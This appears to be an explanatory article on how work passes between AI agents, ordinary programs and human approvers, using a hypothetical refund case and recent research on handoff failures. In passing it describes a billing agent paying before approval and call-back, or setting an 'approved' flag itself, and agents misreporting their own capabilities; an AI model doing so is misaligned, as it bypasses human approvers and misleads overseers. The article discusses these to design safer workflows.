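# Handoffs between AI agents, automated systems and human approvers

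## What a handoff is and who takes part in it

A handoff is any point where one agent, program or person stops working on a task and another continues it. Hospitals have studied handoffs between people for years, at shift changes and when an ambulance crew brings a patient in. In software, the term now covers work passing between AI agents, ordinary programs and the people who must approve some of the steps. This has become routine enough that OpenAI builds it into its developer products. One includes multi-agent orchestration, and another has a runner that handles handoffs.

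### Agents, tool calls and context windows

An agent is a large language model (LLM) that works toward a goal in a loop, calling tools and reading the results. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* similarly defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop."

The tool call needs some explaining, because a language model only produces text. It cannot look up an order or move money. It can write a request in an agreed format, naming a tool and the values to use, and other code does the rest. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the cycle:

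1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of the tools on offer.
2. The model replies with one or more tool requests and stops.
3. The application runs the operations.
4. The application sends the model the whole conversation again, with the results added.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model replies without requesting a tool, or stops for some other reason such as a length limit.

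(For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run the operation.) The requested action doesn't happen until step 3, so a company can check it between the request and the execution.

The model needs step 4 because the interface is stateless by default. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface keeps nothing between requests, so the application has to send the full history every time. A developer can write the earlier replies in that history instead of using the model's own, and the model will continue from them. Anthropic has a beta option that stores the conversation on its servers until five minutes after the last request, but this only changes who keeps the text. Either way, the model has only its training and the text it is given to work from.

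The context window limits the amount of such text. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, every message, every tool result and the model's own reply. Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's other recent models have a window of one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and its older models have 200,000. Recall gets worse as the window fills, and long jobs fill even the larger windows. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, doubts that a 24-hour run will fit into any window currently planned.

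So whatever a giver learned and did not pass on is gone for the receiver, unless a copy survives somewhere the receiver can look, such as a file or a database. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* shows how narrow the passage can be. A subagent, meaning an agent that does a part of the job for another agent, starts with its own instructions, its tools, usually a file of project guidance, and one string of text from the agent that started it. It does not get that agent's conversation, tool results or instructions. When it finishes, only its last message goes back. (There is an exception, a "fork", which copies the whole conversation so far.)

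### A $4,800 refund

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks a company for a $4,800 refund. A triage agent works out what kind of request it is and passes it to a billing agent. The billing agent calls the payment software that sends the money.

Company policy requires a manager to approve any refund above $1,000. It also forbids paying into a newly changed bank account without a call-back, in which an employee phones the customer to confirm the change. This customer has just changed accounts, so the refund has two blockers, conditions that forbid an action until someone with authority resolves them. Each blocker must be cleared separately, because a manager's approval of the amount does not confirm the bank account.

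Vendors use similar roles in their documentation. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* has a triage agent that passes conversations to a billing agent or a refund agent, and Microsoft's *A Tour of the Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) has triage, orders, returns and fraud agents for an online shop.

Letting one agent do all the work is often better than dividing it among several. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) names three situations in which several agents do better: when material from one subtask would clutter the context for the next, when parts of the work can run in parallel, and when specialised tools or instructions help. Otherwise, the drawbacks usually outweigh the benefits. In Anthropic's testing, multi-agent systems used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and some teams that gave planning, execution and review to separate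 agents found that context was lost at every handoff. These are a vendor's figures from January 2026, without a published method, and Anthropic expected the thresholds for using several agents to change as models improve. But OpenAI gives much the same advice: start with one agent and split the work only when the next branch needs different instructions, tools or policy.

The refund meets that test. The triage agent reads messages from anyone who writes in, so a company has good reason not to give it access to the payment tool.

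### Who hands work to whom

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts delegation by whether each side is a human or an AI. It discusses delegation from a human to an agent, from one agent to another, and from an agent to a human. All three occur in the refund, along with a few other handoffs that are easier to miss.

The first handoff is from person to agent, when the customer sends a message. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines this kind of delegation as a transfer of the authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf, and notes that vague instructions in everyday language leave an agent much discretion. For example, "Please refund me" leaves open which account should receive the money.

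The next handoff is between agents, from triage to billing. The billing agent then calls the payment software, an ordinary program that checks that the call has the right form and does what the values in it specify. It won't check whether an account number is new unless somebody has programmed it to. This call is a small step, but it is the hardest part of the refund to undo. Tomašev and colleagues normally reserve the word "delegation" for tasks more complex than a simple subroutine, though they add that outsourcing even a simple subroutine takes care.

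Before it can make that call, the billing agent has to hand a decision to the manager. An approval gate is a point where a run stops until an authorised person or reviewer decides. OpenAI (2026), in a guide for developers migrating from Anthropic's toolkit, recommends one for any action that spends money or changes a live system. The manager is now the receiver, and is in some ways as badly placed as a subagent, because the manager has only the approval request to judge by unless they look for more information. An agent can also give a person a task, such as calling this customer back.

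The manager's answer is a handoff too, from person back to agent. It may come the next morning.

By then the billing agent may be running in a new session, which adds another kind of handoff, from an agent to itself. This kind is easy to overlook because the name, the instructions and probably the model are the same, but the new session starts blank. Osmani, borrowing from Anthropic, compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and remember nothing of the shift before. Agents commonly carry information forward through compaction or notes. Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter version so that the agent can go on working, but it can drop the condition that mattered. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compaction leaves the model with a summary and the five files it opened most recently, according to the company. With notes, the agent writes to a file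 and reads it later.

The handoff record is the material that a receiver gets about earlier work. It can be the full history, a summary, a structured note or a set of files.

### Transfer and delegation

In a transfer, the receiver takes over the task and the sender is no longer involved. In a delegation, the sender assigns part of the task, stays in charge and gets a result back. An agent that delegates to subagents is an orchestrator. For OpenAI, the deciding question is which agent is responsible for the final answer.

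The handoff from triage to billing is a transfer, because the triage agent is finished and the billing agent replies to the customer. If the billing agent then asks a subagent to go through the order history and report the amount paid, that is a delegation. The payment call is also a delegation, as is the request to the manager, who decides one question and returns the case.

The vocabulary in the field is a mess. OpenAI and Microsoft use "handoff" for transfers, and OpenAI files the delegating arrangement under "agents as tools". In *RobotUse* (2026), on the other hand, a "handoff" is a delegation: a main agent gives a subagent a subgoal, its constraints and the relevant context, and a report comes back. The paper writes this as an update to the main agent's history:

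Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ ⊕ (gᵢ, ρ(hᵢ))

Here Hᵢ is the main agent's history before the delegation, gᵢ is the subgoal, hᵢ is everything the subagent saw and did while pursuing it, ρ(hᵢ) is the subagent's report on hᵢ, and ⊕ means "append". The main agent's history gains the subgoal and the report but not hᵢ, so if the report leaves something out, nothing in that history shows the omission. This is true even though both agents run on the same model, because their contexts are separate.

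A transfer has no report ρ, because nobody stays to receive one. An orchestrator that gets a strange result can at least ask again, but a triage agent that has dropped out will not notice if the billing agent misread the case.

### Control, information, rules and authority

*What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit* uses Cohen and colleagues' definition of a hospital handoff as an exchange of information about a patient between health professionals, accompanied by a transfer of either control over the patient or responsibility for the patient. According to *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, attributed at least 35 percent of sentinel events (the gravest incidents) in 2006 to handoff errors, and later estimates link such errors to nearly 80 percent of serious events between 2004 and 2014.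 The gap between these figures is probably due as much to how people count handoff errors as to how often they happen.

It makes sense to treat every handoff to an agent as one that must transfer four things: control, information, rules and authority. Rules and authority are included because an agent has neither until somebody supplies them, whereas a nurse coming on shift already knows the ward's rules and holds a licence.

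Control determines who acts next, and its transfer can fail when both sides have all the facts but disagree about whose turn it is. This happens even between people in the same room. In *Patient handover between ambulance crew and healthcare professionals in Icelandic emergency departments*, participants differed over when during the handover responsibility passes from the ambulance crew to the hospital staff. In the refund example, the triage and billing agents might both answer the customer, or neither might.

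Information is what has happened and what is known so far. It can fail even when the right agent has control, because the record omits a fact or the receiver uses the record poorly. Poor use is more common than one might expect, and a full record doesn't guarantee against it. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models the complete earlier history and had them continue unfinished work from a fixed point. The models met every requirement on only 42 to 58 percent of 739 tasks. This measure is harsh, since each task had between 8 and 17 requirements and the models met 89 to 95 percent of them on average. The team also selected synthetic tasks that depend on the history, so the figures don't carry over to everyday work.

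Rules are the conditions on how the work may continue. A handoff can pass on every fact and still lose a rule, because a prohibition can be reworded as a remark. "Do not pay before the call-back" might reach the billing agent as "bank details recently updated, call-back pending". *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) isolates this problem in experiments with three model calls. The first reviews the full record of a business request and identifies the blocker, and the second writes a handoff note. The third has to choose an action from the note and the task description without seeing the full policy record, so it can't check whether the note understates the blocker.

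Authority is the right to act or to permit an action. It can be missing even when the receiver knows both the facts and the rules, because knowing that a manager must approve something does not make the receiver a manager. Tomašev and colleagues stress that delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as dividing up a task. They worry about chains in which A delegates to B and B to C, and each agent complies with anything that doesn't violate a hard prohibition, so that a small mismatch at the top is passed down the whole chain. Suppose the triage agent's note contains the word "approved". The triage agent had no power to approve $4,800, so the note does not authorize the payment, but the billing agent may have a login that lets it make the payment anyway.

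## How control passes from one agent to another

Control is the easiest of the four to follow because it passes in a few lines of code. A program runs a loop for an agent, and a handoff changes which agent the loop runs. Products differ mainly in what selects the next agent, which can be the model, a rule that a developer wrote, or a mixture of the two.

### Transfer as a tool call

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a transfer is a tool call like any other. Going by OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the refund's first transfer would run like this:

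1. The developer lists the agents that triage may hand over to. The SDK turns each one into a tool, so the billing agent becomes `transfer_to_billing_agent`, with a short description to help the model choose.
2. The customer writes in. The triage agent's model reads the message and requests that tool, just as it might request an order lookup.
3. The SDK recognises the request as a transfer and makes billing the active agent.
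4. The loop starts again with the billing agent's instructions and tools, plus the conversation so far (unless the developer filters it). The next reply to the customer comes from billing.

The two agents may well be the same model running in the same program. Step 3 changes the instructions and the list of tools, so a company can give the payment tool to billing but not to triage.

At step 2 the model can pick the wrong tool, or pick none and answer the customer itself. OpenAI advises developers to mention handoffs in their prompts, because models then respond more reliably, and supplies a standard paragraph for doing so. This makes a correct handoff more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the model may not follow the instruction.

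Developers can use code to narrow the model's choice of receiving agent. A setting called `isEnabled` hides a transfer tool in any run that doesn't meet a condition, and a custom handoff lets the developer's code pick the receiver at the moment of the call. The model can also attach a small structured note to its call, such as the reason "duplicate_charge" and the priority "high", but the note doesn't affect where the case goes. If a developer adds a "department" field, every case still goes to the agent named in the tool. The note is mostly useful for record-keeping. In the Python edition of OpenAI's *Handoffs*, for example, the model gives a reason when it passes a case to an "Escalation agent", and the developer logs it.

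### Delegation and the returned result

The same SDK lets a developer offer a specialist as an ordinary tool. When the orchestrator's model calls that tool, the SDK runs the specialist in its own loop, waits for it to finish, and adds its output to the orchestrator's conversation as a tool result. OpenAI recommends this for bounded jobs such as summarising or classifying.

Docker's agent software has both arrangements too, under confusing names: Docker's *Handoff Tool* makes a transfer, and Docker's *Transfer Task Tool* makes a delegation.

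When a specialist finishes a delegated task, control returns to the orchestrator, which may still ignore the result. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies agents that consult stronger models. In the failed runs, the two dominant errors were ignoring another agent's input and verifying work incorrectly. On SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, ignored input was a particular problem when something other than the agent decided when it should consult. Ignored input was much rarer on τ²-bench, where agents serve customers. These labels describe what went wrong in failed runs and don't prove that the consultations caused the failures. Still, developers who force an agent to consult shouldn't assume that it will use the advice.

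### Transfers fixed by rules

Google Cloud's *Handoff rules* takes the choice away from the model. The developer writes a condition on variables stored with the session, and the rule either forces a transfer as soon as the condition holds or blocks transfers until it does. Rules can also send a case back, for example to retry a failed login. A developer could write similar rules into an agent's instructions, but Google Cloud points out that this control would not be deterministic.

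The refund example illustrates each approach. The customer writes, "You charged me twice and I've moved banks, please send the $4,800 to my new account." In this example, the payment tool belongs to a separate payout agent, and the billing agent can hand over to it.

When models choose the transfers, the triage agent might have one tool for billing and another for account changes, and receive a message that fits both. It probably picks billing. The billing agent's model then has to wait until someone has cleared both blockers before calling `transfer_to_payout_agent`. A good model will usually wait, but if it doesn't, the case goes to payout before the blockers are cleared.

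With a rule, the developer blocks the transfer to payout until this condition holds:

(amount ≤ 1,000 OR manager approved) AND (account unchanged OR call-back confirmed)

At first both bracketed conditions are false. The manager's approval makes the first one true, but the transfer stays blocked, whatever the model writes, until the call-back makes the second one true.

Google's visual editor can't express this rule because it doesn't allow ANDs and ORs in the same condition. A blocking rule can't use custom code either, so the developer has to submit the condition through the API, and the editor then shows it as read-only. A developer in a hurry might simplify the rule to "manager approved AND call-back confirmed", which would delay every $20 refund.

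The rule also depends on reliable variables. The amount should come from the order database, and the approval from whatever system the manager uses. If the billing agent can set "manager approved" itself after reading the word "approved" in triage's note, the rule will let the payment through and the log will look correct. The rule governs only transfers, so it can't stop a payment the billing agent makes with its own login to the payment software, which it had in the original set-up.

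Microsoft's Agent Framework has a similar problem. It offers fixed sequences and branches as well as model-chosen handoffs. A branch might test a field such as "needs more sources", but agents produce chat text, so somebody has to write code that turns a writer agent's text into that field.

### A graph of permitted transfers

Microsoft's handoff orchestration is a compromise between the two approaches. The developer declares the agents and the directed links between them, and the framework gives each agent one handoff tool for each outgoing link. The model can choose only among those links. In Microsoft's online shop, the returns agent can pass a case to the fraud agent, which can't pass it to anyone. Each link has a description that the sending model reads. The description for the link from returns to fraud is "Suspected return fraud or abuse."

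This prevents handoffs to receivers outside the graph, and Microsoft presents it as preventing misrouting at the level of the workflow. The returns agent can still misroute within the graph, for example by sending an honest customer to the fraud agent.

The defaults affect which agent takes over, and they differ between the .NET and Python versions. In .NET, an agent can use only the links that the developer declared. In Python, if the developer declares no links, every agent can hand off to every other. When the customer writes again, Python sends the message to the last specialist by default, while .NET sends it back to triage unless the developer switches that off. In .NET, a customer who answers billing's question with "yes, that's the right account" could therefore end up talking to triage.

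### Handoffs between organisations

These methods don't work when the receiver belongs to another company, because the sender can't replace the instructions of an agent on that company's server. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers this case. Google published it in April 2025, version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The sender sees a "card" describing the agent, an identifier for the task, and the task's states, but not the agent's tools, memory or plan. This is delegation, because the sender stays and waits for a result.

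Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines nine task states:

| State | Meaning | Type |
|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | The agent has acknowledged the task | Active |
| WORKING | The agent is processing it | Active |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | The agent needs more input from the user | Interrupted |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | The agent needs authentication to go on | Interrupted |
| COMPLETED | The task finished successfully | Final |
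| FAILED | The task ended in an error | Final |
| CANCELED | Cancellation ended the task early | Final |
| REJECTED | The agent declined the task, at the start or later | Final |
| UNSPECIFIED | The state is unknown | None |

A final state really is final: a further message to that task produces an error.

AUTH_REQUIRED is the most relevant state for approvals. Its definition mentions only authentication, but Ghumare describes a wider use, in which an agent stops because it needs a credential or a person's approval. If the client is itself an agent working for someone else, it can put its own task into the same state and pass the request up until it reaches someone who can decide. The state itself grants no permission, and a credential obtained during one interruption doesn't automatically cover later messages. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) adds that the specification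 deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY has an interest in pointing out this gap because it offers identity software to fill it, but the specification does leave these points undefined.

A2A doesn't specify which agent should get the task either. There is no standard registry of agents, and a card lists skills as names, tags and examples, so the sender needs a model to match the task to a card or its own routing table.

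Put side by side, the mechanisms compare as follows:

| Mechanism | Who chooses the next agent | Who owns the answer | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer as a tool call | The sender's model | The receiver | The receiver is on the developer's list |
| Delegation as a tool call | The orchestrator's model | The orchestrator | Control returns if the specialist finishes |
| Handoff rule | The developer's condition | The agent holding the case after the rule acts | The same variables always give the same result |
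| Graph of permitted transfers | The sender's model, among declared links | The agent now active | No transfer leaves the graph |
| A2A | The client's model or routing table | The client | Shared task states, with errors for illegal moves |

None of them guarantees that the case reaches the right agent.

### Wrong receivers

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured how often models get this wrong in a simulated contract review. Only one reviewer had access to the policy evidence the job required. In 149 of 240 runs (62.1 percent), the contract went to someone else because the routing favoured confidence over the capability the task needed. Across the ten models, with 24 runs each, the rate ranged from 16.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 91.7 percent for Mistral Large 3. Of the changes the team tried, removing time pressure helped most.

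The simulation was designed to bring out this failure, so 62 percent is not an estimate for ordinary business. Later steps also caught many of the errors, and only 6 runs went through the full sequence of failures to an approval. After the team repaired the workflow, misrouting fell to 0 of 20 new runs. This is encouraging, but the retest used only one model, and the true rate could still be as high as about 16 percent with 20 clean runs.

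An agent can also fail to hand over at all. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, each with private files and tools. The agents had a directory of their peers, but whether they contacted anyone depended mostly on whether the task text said that a peer held the missing document. One agent on an antitrust case listed an expert's report as "not provided" although a peer it had never contacted had the file. Adding new agents to a team often disrupted routing that had worked before.

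A handoff to the right agent can still fail if that agent misjudges what it can do. One agent in these runs reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could reach the web through a script. Such false reports spread because other agents accepted them and stopped trying. For the refund, it would be prudent to tell triage explicitly that billing holds the payment history, and to test periodically whether billing can still open it.

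### Loops, deadlocks and time limits

Two agents can return a case to each other indefinitely, even when each decision is defensible. Billing might return a case to triage because nobody has confirmed the customer's identity, and triage might send it back because the message is about money. A graph of permitted transfers doesn't prevent this if it has links in both directions, as Microsoft's shop does between returns and orders. Delegation can also loop. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw orchestrating agents keep asking the same peers after those peers had answered "unavailable", and in teams that grew over time the inquiries went on endlessly without producing a submission.

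The usual remedy is to count turns or handoffs and stop at a limit. Microsoft's Python version lets a developer cap the number of turns each agent takes without user input, or write a condition that ends the conversation. Microsoft's training unit *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation* recommends at most three or four handoffs in a chain. When a handoff fails, the system should retry the same agent if the fault looks temporary, try a different agent if the first lacks the ability, and otherwise return the case to the orchestrator. After two failed attempts with different agents, the orchestrator should send the case for human review.

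The unit's sample code stops after four outputs, prints a message about returning the results to the orchestrator, and leaves the loop without returning anything. The developer has to write that step, which is easy to miss. Without it, the limit prevents an endless loop but the refund is abandoned.

In a deadlock, two agents each wait for the other. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* warns that deadlocks are silent because each operation looks healthy on its own. AWS advises treating any wait beyond a set time as a suspected deadlock and responding automatically by reassigning the task, notifying a person, or both.

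It is hard to choose how long to wait, because a manager who will approve the refund tomorrow morning and a pair of deadlocked agents both look inactive from outside. A2A's interrupted states help identify the first case. A task in AUTH_REQUIRED is waiting for a decision, so the developer can give it a day instead of ten minutes. These states don't help when two agents' tasks are both marked WORKING. According to Shekkizhar and colleagues, current A2A software has no way to distinguish a pending request from a deadlock. Not waiting long enough is also a problem. In their runs, lead agents routinely filed the finished work before their peers had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

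Some timeouts come from configuration. By default, A2A's call for sending a message doesn't return until the task reaches a final or interrupted state. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute job, where the connection may drop while the other agent is still working. If the sender treats that as a failure and tries another agent, two agents may be working on the same refund. The sender can avoid this by asking for an immediate return and then checking on the task, keeping a stream open for updates, or registering an address for notifications.

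AWS separates the triggers for calling a person from those for calling another agent. An agent should call another agent when the task needs an ability it lacks, and a person when its confidence is low, the stakes are high or it has run out of retries. If a developer merges the two sets of triggers, either people get too many routine cases or risky cases go through automatically.

### How many failures arise between agents

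The usually cited figure for the share of failures that arise between agents comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). They studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators, and sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the work. The latest version of the paper covers 1,642 recorded runs and attributes about 32 percent of failures to misalignment between agents. An earlier version gave 36.94 percent, the figure repeated in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both percentages are shares of the recorded failures, not of all runs.

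This third leaves out most of the looping. Agents repeating a step made up 15.7 percent of failures, and agents continuing when they should have stopped made up another 12.4 percent. Cemri and colleagues count both under system design. That is reasonable because a single agent can do either, but some of those loops were presumably two agents passing work back and forth. The study also used older models.

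Do more handoffs mean more failures? *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reanalyses the same data with a simple model. If each handoff goes wrong independently with probability q, then the chance that at least one of h handoffs goes wrong is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ʰ

If q, the chance that a single handoff causes trouble, is 10 percent, the chance of trouble rises to 41 percent with five handoffs and 65 percent with ten. In two of the frameworks, ChatDev and Magentic, the number of handoffs was enough to account for the misalignment. In three others, the fit required a large baseline, between 0.525 and 0.743, that didn't depend on the number of handoffs. But that number hardly varied in those three frameworks, so their data can't properly test whether misalignment rises with handoffs. The analysis also had to drop two frameworks, one of them with 597 runs, because the logs or the design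 gave no usable count of handoffs.

The newer studies don't give a figure to replace "about a third". Shekkizhar and colleagues tested late-2026 models and list 20 types of failure, but make no claims about how often they occur. Ma and colleagues do report rates, each for a single scenario they designed.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 failed debates in which several open-weight models argued towards an answer. Failures to recover or correct a mistake appeared in 94.9 percent of them, though a debate could have several kinds of failure at once. In a sample of 500 successful debates, 91.2 percent contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were about equally common in failed and successful debates, but the agents in successful debates were much better at recovering. Putting the agents in a hierarchy made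 them switch between answers less but did not reduce the overall failure rate. I wouldn't apply these percentages to a handoff such as passing on a refund, because debating an answer is a different task.

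## What the receiver must be told

After the transfer, the billing agent controls the refund, but how well it can continue depends largely on the handoff record. A long record takes more work to read, and the receiver may miss the part that matters, but a short one works only if its writer correctly guessed what the receiver would need.

### Five forms of handoff record

The simplest approach is to pass on the full conversation history, as OpenAI's Agents SDK does by default. Nobody has to decide what the receiving agent needs, but that agent also gets every irrelevant lookup, and the application sends the whole history again with each call to the model.

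A developer who wants to pass on less can attach an input filter, a function that edits the history before the receiver gets it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the function takes three groups of items: the history from before the current run, the items agents produced earlier in the run, and those from the current turn, including the transfer call and its result. It returns the same structure without the items the developer's code removed.

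One of the SDK's ready-made filters removes all tool calls. This is sensible if triage ran twenty product searches that billing doesn't need. But suppose triage also looked up the customer's profile and found that the bank account changed yesterday. The filter deletes that result, so billing's copy won't include the date unless triage repeated it in a message. The transfer is itself a tool call, so the filter also deletes any reason triage attached to it.

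A free-form summary is shorter still. The SDK has an option that collapses the earlier transcript into a single message, and developers can supply their own function to write that message. On a second transfer, the SDK unpacks the collapsed history before building a new message, which avoids putting one summary inside another. In many other systems, a model writes the summary in prose. The receiver can read it quickly but can't tell what it omits.

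A structured note has fixed fields. If the developer defines fields for a transfer, the SDK checks the model's entries against them and raises an error when the note is missing or has the wrong form. It can't check whether the entries are true. Subagents can also report back with a structured note. In *RobotUse*, where the subagent controls a robot, its report covers the outcome and the reason for it, the current camera image, the subagent's choices and revisions, and any unresolved issues.

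The last form is shared files. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* suggests that subagents save their work in an external store and send the lead agent only a reference, so that the lead agent doesn't have to retell the work and lose details. In *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents build engineering simulations in three phases and hand over only through files with a fixed layout, which an engineer approves. The agent that carries out the plan never receives the original problem specification, so the plan for each step has to be complete in itself.

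| Form | What it costs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | The most text on every model call | The receiver overlooks the fact that matters |
| Filtered history | Less text, but code to maintain | The filter removes something the receiver needed |
| Free summary | Usually a model call to write it | It omits a detail and nothing marks the gap |
| Structured note | A model call and a set of agreed fields | A fact that fits no field drops out |
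| Shared files | Little text at first, extra reading later | The receiver doesn't open the file, or another agent has changed it |

### How much work a record saves

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measures the effects of these choices by interrupting coding agents. It defines "handoff debt" as the extra work a receiver does because the record was inadequate.

The experiment used 75 tasks, rated at between 15 minutes and 4 hours of work, from SWE-bench Verified, a more reliable subset of the SWE-bench software bugs. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, started each task. The experiment saved the state of the code after the model's first change, after the first test result that followed, and after the first change following a failed test. All 75 tasks reached the first two points and 31 reached the third, which gives 181 interruption points.

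At each point a second agent took over the same files and the same task description. Only the record differed:

- no record, so the agent had only the files
- the raw trace, with every command, result and edit up to that point
- summary notes in free prose
- structured notes with fixed fields

Three models served as the second agent: Qwen again, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Mistral's Devstral Small 2. Each did 724 takeovers, for 2,172 in all. The table gives the median numbers of events and tokens per takeover. An event is one action by the model or one result from a tool, and the token count is the total the model read over the whole takeover.

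| Record | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% solved, 99 events, 1.63M tokens | 42.5%, 49, 738k | 34.3%, 175, 3.94M |
| Raw trace | 52.5%, 41, 811k | 49.2%, 21, 300k | 49.2%, 73, 1.66M |
| Summary notes | 51.4%, 53, 602k | 44.2%, 33, 319k | 43.6%, 123, 2.30M |
| Structured notes | 50.8%, 55, 660k | 43.6%, 39, 317k | 44.8%, 125, 2.30M |

Every kind of record saved work, cutting events by 20 to 59 percent and tokens by 42 to 63 percent. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the notes because the token counts exclude the tokens used to write them.

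It may seem odd that the raw trace saved tokens at all. The median first prompt was 87,000 characters with the trace, against 7,200 with no record and about 10,000 with either kind of note. But an agent's model reads its whole history again at every call. If a takeover needs n calls, the first prompt has p tokens and each call adds g tokens, the model reads

n·p + g·n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. Take g = 1,000. With a short first prompt of 2,000 tokens and 50 calls, the total is about 1.3 million. With a first prompt of 22,000 tokens and only 20 calls, it is 630,000. These are made-up numbers, but they show why a long record can pay for itself if it prevents enough exploration.

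The effect on solved tasks was smaller and less consistent. The raw trace raised the solved rate for all three models, by 6.1 points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. Only Devstral clearly benefited from notes, gaining about 10 points. Qwen and Gemma gained between 1.1 and 5.0 points with notes, which could be due to chance.

These averages also mix two different jobs. At 61 of the 181 points, the first agent had already fixed the bug, and the second agent only had to leave the fix alone. Devstral kept the fix in 77 percent of these cases without a record and in 93 to 98 percent with one. So a statement that the work is finished is one of the most useful things a record can contain. At the 110 points where the bug was still unfixed and the first agent had broken nothing else, agents without a record finished 14 to 24 percent of the tasks. A good record saved a lot of effort,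 but even the best record for each model only raised this to between 24 and 28 percent.

Records mattered most when the handoff came after a failed test. The files show what the first agent changed, but not what it tested, what failed or why it made the last change. In these handoffs, the raw trace raised Devstral's solved rate from 19.4 to 38.7 percent. Summary notes lowered Gemma's from 38.7 to 32.3 percent, though that is a difference of only two tasks out of 31.

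### The fields of a structured note

Ordinary code fills in half of KC and Budathoki's structured note from the logs and the saved files:

- whether the repository has changed
- which source files changed
- other files the agent left behind
- the result of testing since the latest change
- the last test command
- the evidence from that test
- whether the task still needs work

A model fills in the rest:

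- its understanding of the problem
- the work completed
- the evidence observed
- failures and errors
- remaining uncertainty
- what may need undoing
- the recommended next action

This division is worth copying. The log has the exact command for each test, which a model can misreport. Only a model can supply the reason for an edit or a doubt about it, because no log contains them. In keeping with the difference in reliability, the second agent was instructed to treat the record as historical notes and check important claims against the files.

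Fixed fields don't always work best. In one task, the structured note included the bug, the relevant test and the doubt about the first agent's partial fix, and only the agent with that note solved it. In another, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the agent with that note failed while the agents with the summary and the raw trace succeeded. In a third, only the agent with the raw trace succeeded. When KC and Budathoki inspected runs by hand, they found three recurring problems: short notes that kept the general account but left out an exact command or warning, agents that trusted the first agent's wrong interpretation, and agents that wasted effort on dead ends in the raw trace.

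The savings held up when the other two models did the first part of the work, across 6,120 takeovers. All three models are fairly small, and every task had a fixed description and a test that decided success. A refund is less clear-cut, and there is no test at the end to show whether the right person got the money.

### Notes written from notes

In those experiments, the job changed hands once and the task description included the goal. Long jobs can change hands many times, and the agents may have to work out how something behaves as they go. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this harder case using 56 small text games with hidden rules.

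One game shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the player has first made one other move. The player has to discover all of this by trying. Each attempt, called a "life", is scored by the number of marks reached, from 0 to 5. Each life starts from a different situation, so the player can reuse the rules but not a memorised sequence of moves.

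The rules of every game fit in 300 characters, and Liu's setup includes a note stating them for each game. The weakest model tested reached the goal in 95.8 percent of lives with this note and 0.6 percent without it. So when agents fail, the main reason is probably not a lack of space in the note or a lack of skill in the player.

Liu compared six conditions:

| Condition | What the player gets | What the writer of the note sees |
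|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | No note |
| Oracle | The designer's note | No new note |
| Relay | The previous agent's 300-character note | That note and its own life |
| Compaction relay | The previous agent's 300-character note | That note, its own life and the record of every earlier life |
| Record relay | The record of every earlier life | No note |
| Memory | One agent plays all eight lives and keeps everything | No note |

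The last four conditions each ran for eight lives, and Liu scored lives 5 to 8. All six models did worse in the relay than with memory. The share of learning lost is (M − R)/(M − S), where S, R and M are the average scores in the solo, relay and memory conditions. This share ranged from 19 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth life. The other two chains got only as far as a single agent after 2.5 or 3 lives.

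The other two conditions help locate the loss. If C is the score in the compaction relay and F the score in the record relay, then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The three terms are the cost of changing agents, the cost of compressing the record once and the cost of compressing it repeatedly. For GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where it lost most, the figures are

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

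A new agent that read the complete record did not play measurably worse than one that had played from the start. Fitting the record into 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82, or 70 percent of the total loss. That share was 82 percent for GPT-6 Astra but only 40 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model that also had trouble summarising a full record.

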